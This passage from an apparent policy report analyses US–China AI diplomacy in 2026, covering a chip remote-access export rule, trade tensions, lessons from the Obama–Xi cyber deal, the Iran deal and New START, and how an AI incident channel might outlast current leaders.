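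The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also leads the American side of the AI dialogue, so Beijing could not dismiss the rule as the work of an agency the negotiators did not control.

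WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes the unusual wording as a sign that American agencies had disagreed about issuing the rule. It also questions the rule's legal basis, because BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not subject to export controls and had backed a bill to extend its authority. If a court decided that BIS needed that bill, it could strike down the rule, whatever Trump had told Xi about it.

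Supporters of chip controls think the controls give Washington bargaining power because China wants the chips. Amodei wants the United States to pursue coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". In Gan's model, slowing the follower also makes a pause easier to sustain. Critics think the controls destroy the trust an agreement would need. Beijing called the November rule "economic coercion", and its delegation in Geneva in 2024 had turned a conversation about AI risk into one about export controls.

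The record of the Cold War supports both views. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy new missiles in Europe while negotiating about them. When the first missiles arrived in November 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out. Four years later the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned that whole class of missiles. Pressure worked, but it first stopped the talks for more than a year. A fast takeoff might be over before talks resumed after a break that long.

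NATO had also said from the start that it would give up its missiles if the Soviets gave up theirs. Washington has made no such offer on chips. BIS presents the November rule as a way to protect national security, and a government has no reason to make concessions over a control that the other side will never lift.

Accusations of copying cause a similar dispute in the other direction. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to train their own models. A promise from Beijing to stop this would be a useful test of its control over Chinese companies. If the copying ended, Washington would have some reason to think that China could also enforce a limit on training. If it continued, American officials would not know whether Beijing was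 unable or unwilling to stop it.

### The business advisory, the trade truce and the new Congress

On 30 November three American agencies warned companies that China's business environment had deteriorated significantly. They cited possible penalties for obeying US export controls and possible travel restrictions on workers and executives. China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the United States should "stop its malicious smearing", according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. One of the agencies was the Office of the US Trade Representative, whose head had helped negotiate the AI incident channel two months earlier.

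The dispute matters for verification because suppliers must ask who owns and uses a data centre to comply with American rules, and in China those questions could now bring a penalty. An agreement to count chips would need an explicit exemption from such penalties and safe passage for the people counting them.

The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, a week after the new Congress convenes. Comments on the chip rule close on 19 January, and data centre operators who already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February to get licences. An unfinished tariff deal adds to the strain, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). If the truce lapsed and tariffs rose, either government could easily suspend the AI talks, which the same officials run. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that the two sides may prefer to begin with an easier subject,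 such as farm trade, which could build trust. Trump also has a reason to want a farm deal after his party's losses in the midterm elections.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in those elections. Their leaders support an AI safety bill, but Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and Congress would need two thirds of each chamber to override a veto. A national reporting requirement is more likely to become law than it was a year ago, and it would do more for the incident channel than another summit statement.

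The new Congress could also make it harder for Trump to trade chips for Chinese concessions. Amodei supports three bills on chip controls, including the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China much as it can block arms sales. Another, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to have a way of confirming their location. This is meant to catch smugglers, but inspectors could also use it if the two countries ever agreed to count each other's chips.

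### How three earlier agreements ended

| | Obama–Xi cyber agreement | Iran nuclear deal | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | September 2015 | July 2015 | February 2011 |
| Status in the United States | Political commitment | Political commitment | Treaty that the Senate approved by 71 votes to 26 |
| Main promise | Neither government will steal trade secrets to help its companies | Iran limits its nuclear programme and gets relief from sanctions | The US and Russia each deploy at most 1,550 strategic warheads |
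| Who checked | Each side's own intelligence agencies and companies | International inspectors | Each side's inspectors |
| How it ended | By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it | Trump withdrew in May 2018 | Russia suspended it in February 2023, and it expired in February 2026 |

The cyber agreement is the closest precedent for a US–China deal on AI. The US had charged five Chinese officers with hacking in 2014 and was preparing sanctions when Xi accepted it. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported a sharp fall in intrusions by groups based in China, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. One likely cause was Xi's reform of the armed forces, which brought military hackers under tighter central control. Xi may have found the promise easy to make because he already wanted that control. A promise to restrain China's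 AI companies would be harder if he did not already want to restrain them.

Ministers met three times under the cyber agreement before Obama left office. The Trump administration replaced those meetings with a new dialogue, which was held once, in October 2017. By the time American officials openly accused China of breaking the agreement in late 2018, a trade war had begun, and China had much less to lose by ignoring its promise.

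The Iran deal had the strongest inspections of the three, and inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits when Trump withdrew. The agreement was meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other countries would have time to respond if it cheated, but it couldn't stop a new American president from withdrawing. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. Models like Gan's leave out the same danger, because they cover whether a country would gain by cheating in secret and not whether a new leader might withdraw openly. An open withdrawal at least gives the other side notice, but notice is of little use to a country that has already handed over something it can't take back.

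New START lasted longest. American and Russian inspectors made more than 300 visits under it, and a joint commission normally met twice a year to settle technical disputes. The treaty stayed in force through Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and Trump's first term, and Biden and Putin extended it in 2021, two days before it was due to expire. But inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended the treaty a year after it invaded Ukraine. Russia said it would stay within the limits anyway, which suggests that it still valued them after it had stopped admitting inspectors.

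Three cases are too few to prove what makes an agreement last. Narrow scope probably helped New START, since the two sides could keep counting warheads while they disagreed on almost everything else. The joint commission also helped by stopping small disputes from becoming reasons to leave. But regular technical meetings did not save the Iran deal once an American president decided that his country gained nothing from it. The best protection seems to be a benefit that each side would miss and that its next government would also value.

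### A channel that depends on two leaders

In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they were "never going to have a problem" as long as "you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029, and Xi, who is 73, has no announced successor. *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, by Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the leaders' May arrangement as bilateral, "leader-centric" and transactional. Liu values the new Board of Trade more than China's agreement to buy aircraft and soybeans, because purchases can slip while a standing body lets both governments keep bargaining. Broader US–China dialogues from before 2017 did not outlast a change of president, which may be a reason to prefer narrow ones.

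The AI incident channel has two of the features that seem to help: its scope is narrow, and both countries would gain from an early warning. Hass and Chan of the Brookings Institution recount that, before the May summit, Treasury officials spoke of cooperation on security and on threats from non-state groups. But the channel still lacks a technical body that meets regularly. Asia Society warns that if agencies can't test models, define thresholds and follow up, the leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process". It adds that senior American officials change every four years.

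Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026) summarises a RAND paper of May 2026 that proposes five lines of effort, on the premise that keeping options open for later cooperation with China serves American interests. Keeping options open is sensible when political commitment may come late or disappear. The past agreements suggest preserving the work that agencies can do without a treaty, such as testing monitoring equipment, agreeing on definitions and getting to know their counterparts. Most of that work would still be useful after a change of leader, and researchers can continue some of it when political relations break down. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* finds that research ties between the two countries have held up while official cooperation on AI collapsed.

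The incident channel would last longer if career officials ran it from an office like the State Department's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. That center has worked under seven presidents, partly because few politicians take an interest in its daily business. Without a similar office in China, the channel would depend on whether Xi was willing to respond.

A takeoff lasting months could begin and end under the same US and Chinese leaders, so elections would matter less than how fast each government could act. New START took ten months to go from signature to entry into force, while the November chip rule took effect three days after filing. To act quickly, Washington would probably rely on orders like the chip rule, which companies could challenge in court. Congress could reduce the delay by deciding beforehand when a president may order developers to stop a training run and how quickly a court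 must review the order.

If takeoff took years, the governments would have time to pass laws, but the agreement would have to outlast the people who made it. Plan A would have to survive the American presidential elections of 2032 and 2036, and very probably a change of leader in China.
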